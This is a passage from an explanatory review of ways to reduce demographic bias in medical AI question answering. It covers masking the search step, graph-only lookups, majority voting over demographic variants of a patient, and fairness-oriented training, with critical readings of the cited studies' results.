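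Another possibility is to alter the demographic information inside the model. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) looked for this information in the numbers that OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, computes as it reads. Information about gender was concentrated in a few places, while information about race was more spread out and would probably be harder to remove cleanly.

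### Masking only the search

A developer could give the masked text to the entity linker or search program and the full vignette to the language model. The patient name "Alexander" would then no longer add facts about Alexander disease to the subgraph, and the model's input would still include another patient's pregnancy. But the search would miss the graph's warning about isotretinoin in pregnancy, so the model would have to rely on its training to identify the danger.

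Masking the added word before entity linking does not remove it from the encoder's input, so in QA-GNN the word could still affect the graph computation. If the word matches no node, masking it there has no effect.

Masking the search may do more for systems that retrieve text. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, added racial, ethnic and gender labels to medical questions and compared the documents retrieved for each version. The overlap, meaning the number of documents the versions share divided by the number retrieved for any of them, ranged from 61% to 76% across their tests. The system normally retrieved 15 passages per question, so two versions that share 12 have an overlap of 12 ÷ 18, or 67%. Masking the search would raise the overlap to 100%, but some of the difference may be noise, because the team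 did not measure how much a harmless rewording lowers the overlap.

More consistent retrieval might not make the answers fairer either. With 15 passages, BM25 had an overlap of 70.8% and Contriever 63.9%, yet the largest accuracy gap between groups was 11 percentage points with BM25 and 7 with Contriever. Contriever also gave higher accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. In one of the team's error cases, the search found a guideline recommending ACE inhibitors for mild hypertension, but the model still chose a beta-blocker.

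### Letting the graph decide

A system could remove the language model's influence by answering from the graph alone with a fixed database query, as one program did in the PrimeKG study by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru. Such a program has learned no associations with the word "Black", so the word's presence in a question could affect the answer only if the program wrongly treated it as a medical term.

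The researchers tested their program only on simple lookups, though, not on MedQA. For the exam question about the 27-year-old with pain when urinating, a fixed query might count how many of the patient's findings each disease can explain. Chlamydia can cause white blood cells in the urine with a culture that grows nothing, but so can tuberculosis of the urinary tract, which is one of the wrong options. To choose between them, the query would also have to use the three-day history and the recent unprotected sex.

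Suppose a lookup program answers a share k of four-option questions correctly and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.

To match the 92.7% that GPT-5.2 scored on MedQA without a graph, k would have to be about 90%.

The program could pass questions it can't answer by lookup to a language model instead of guessing. If lookups covered 30% of questions and the model changed 8% of its answers on the rest, 5.6% of all answers would change. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because lookups work best on clear factual questions, while demographic effects tend to be largest in ambiguous cases.

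### Asking about several versions of the patient

A system can also ask the same question about several demographic versions of the patient and return the most common answer for all of them. Suppose six versions receive the answers B, B, A, B, A and B. The system then returns B for all six. If A was correct, voting has made the system more consistent but replaced two correct answers with wrong ones.

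Ji and colleagues tested voting with four language models and retrieved text. They combined four racial or ethnic labels with three genders, which gave up to 12 versions of a question, although some experiments varied only one attribute and used four to six. For open-ended questions, the system grouped similar answers and chose one from the largest group.

The team used two measures of disparity, which it calls demographic parity (DP) and equal opportunity (EO):

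DP disparity = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g′)|

EO disparity = max |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g′)|

Ŷ = 1 means the model answered correctly, G is the patient's group, and the maximum is over all pairs of groups. DP disparity is therefore the largest accuracy gap between any two groups. EO disparity is the same gap among "truly answerable" questions (Y = 1). Every exam question has a right answer, so it is unclear which questions this condition excludes or why the two measures differ.

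The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-8B on MedMCQA. The three methods between "plain" and "majority vote" add an instruction to the prompt: to reason step by step, to check the answer under other demographic labels, or to rely less on demographic terms.

| Method | Accuracy | DP disparity | EO disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.7% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
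| Checking other labels | 21.3% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Relying less on demographic terms | 21.0% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Majority vote, with changed prompts | 22.9% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The disparities fell by almost half, but voting accounts for only part of the drop. With the changed prompts but no vote, the disparities were 0.09 and 0.08, so the vote lowered each by 0.02. The paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so this could be due to chance.

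Low accuracy is also a serious problem. Guessing among four options would score 25%, more than any method in the table. On MedQA, the best of the four models reached 34% with voting, and Llama 3 8B scored 11.2% without it. Results this low may mean the models often failed to answer in the expected format, in which case the disparities might partly reflect formatting errors.

It is also odd that any disparity remains after voting. If the system polls the same set of versions for every patient, every group gets the same answer and both disparities should be zero. Ji and colleagues don't explain the remaining 0.07 and 0.06. Perhaps the system polled different versions for different groups, or the model's answers varied randomly between runs. Even a disparity of zero would show only that the vote hid the differences, not that the model had become less biased.

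Some of the improvement might come from asking several times, which averages out random errors. Researchers could check this by asking about the neutral patient equally often and comparing the results. In a related study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten significant differences between groups. Telling the models to repeat their diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results produced four, and telling them to think step by step produced none. Accuracy did not change significantly.

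But the study made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. At the 0.05 threshold, about 14 would be significant by chance, and the researchers found 14. The differences between prompts are therefore weak evidence that either alternative reduces bias.

Voting on 12 versions takes 12 times as many model runs as answering once. A program must also find and replace the demographic words to create the versions, so voting, like masking, can remove attributes that affect the right answer. A male version of the pregnant patient with acne makes no sense, and versions that leave out her pregnancy could outvote the safe answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that voting may hide medically relevant differences between groups.

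### Training for consistent answers

Training can make a model less responsive to demographic words without removing them. For a multiple-choice model such as QA-GNN, one possible objective is

L = L_answer + λ × D(p(a | x), p(a | x ⊕ c)).

L_answer rewards right answers, D measures how much the option probabilities differ between the two versions of the vignette, and λ sets the penalty's strength. QA-GNN's original training corresponds to λ = 0. The penalty would discourage demographic effects through both the encoder and the graph, at least for the kinds of words and questions used in training. Developers would still need to know which vignettes should have the same answer for everyone.

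Nobody appears to have trained a graph-grounded medical model this way, but there are related experiments with language models. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024), a teacher model answered a question without demographics. The model in training then gave two answers to the same question with demographics added, and the researchers trained it to prefer the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's.

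They did this with about 1,500 questions and four models. Differences between groups shrank on vignettes about pain treatment, referrals and imaging, and triage, and accuracy did not drop substantially on 500 PubMedQA questions. The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher, so the improvement did not depend on copying a stronger model. These are the most encouraging medical results for training, although an automatic measure of similarity in meaning may miss a small change in wording that reverses the advice.

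*Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents EquityGuard, which trains a model to represent different versions of a question in similar ways. On MedQA and MedMCQA, it lowered Llama 3 8B's average error rate across race and sex categories from 21.2% to 19.8% and narrowed the range across those categories from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. Across six other categories, including disability, homelessness and low income, the range widened from 17.3 points to 19.5, mainly because errors fell most for low-income patients, who already had the lowest rate. The paper reports average falls of 28% and 32% in its two disparity measures, which don't show this widening.

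Reducing one bias can increase another. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in difficult published cases and trained GPT-4o mini on a balanced set of the resulting versions. The accuracy gap between male and female patients narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.0. For each ethnicity, the table shows the difference in accuracy from cases that gave no ethnicity.

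| Patient | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Asian | −3.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Black | +2.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Hispanic | −1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| White | −3.5 points | +1.5 points |

The largest gap between two ethnic groups grew from about six points to about eight. This training rewarded correct answers on a balanced set but did not penalise the model for answering two versions of a case differently, which may be why the answers did not become more consistent.

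Demir and colleagues do penalise such differences. They trained a small language model with a reward model, which scores its answers, and found that ordinary training for helpfulness increased demographic bias. This was partly because the reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person.

Their best method compares answers for two groups under the same prompt:

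L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Here x and x′ are the two versions of the prompt, y and y′ are the model's answers to them, r is the reward and E is an average over many answers. The function τ swaps demographic words, so that an answer written for a man reads like one written for a woman. The loss is zero when answers written for either group would score equally well on average.

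This method slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it. A simpler method, which made the model's word-by-word predictions similar for both groups, worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended answers. For example, when asked how to save money, the model told a white person that race was irrelevant but directed a Black person to Black-led institutions. Testing a model on medical exam questions could miss the same kind of difference in its advice to patients.

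The researchers also trained the model on a mixture of prompts, applying the best method's penalty only to those where both groups should get the same answer. In ratings by other AI models, its open-ended answers still used demographic information appropriately when the question required it. But it did worse than a model trained without the penalty on multiple-choice questions about jobs and the law where the groups should be treated differently.
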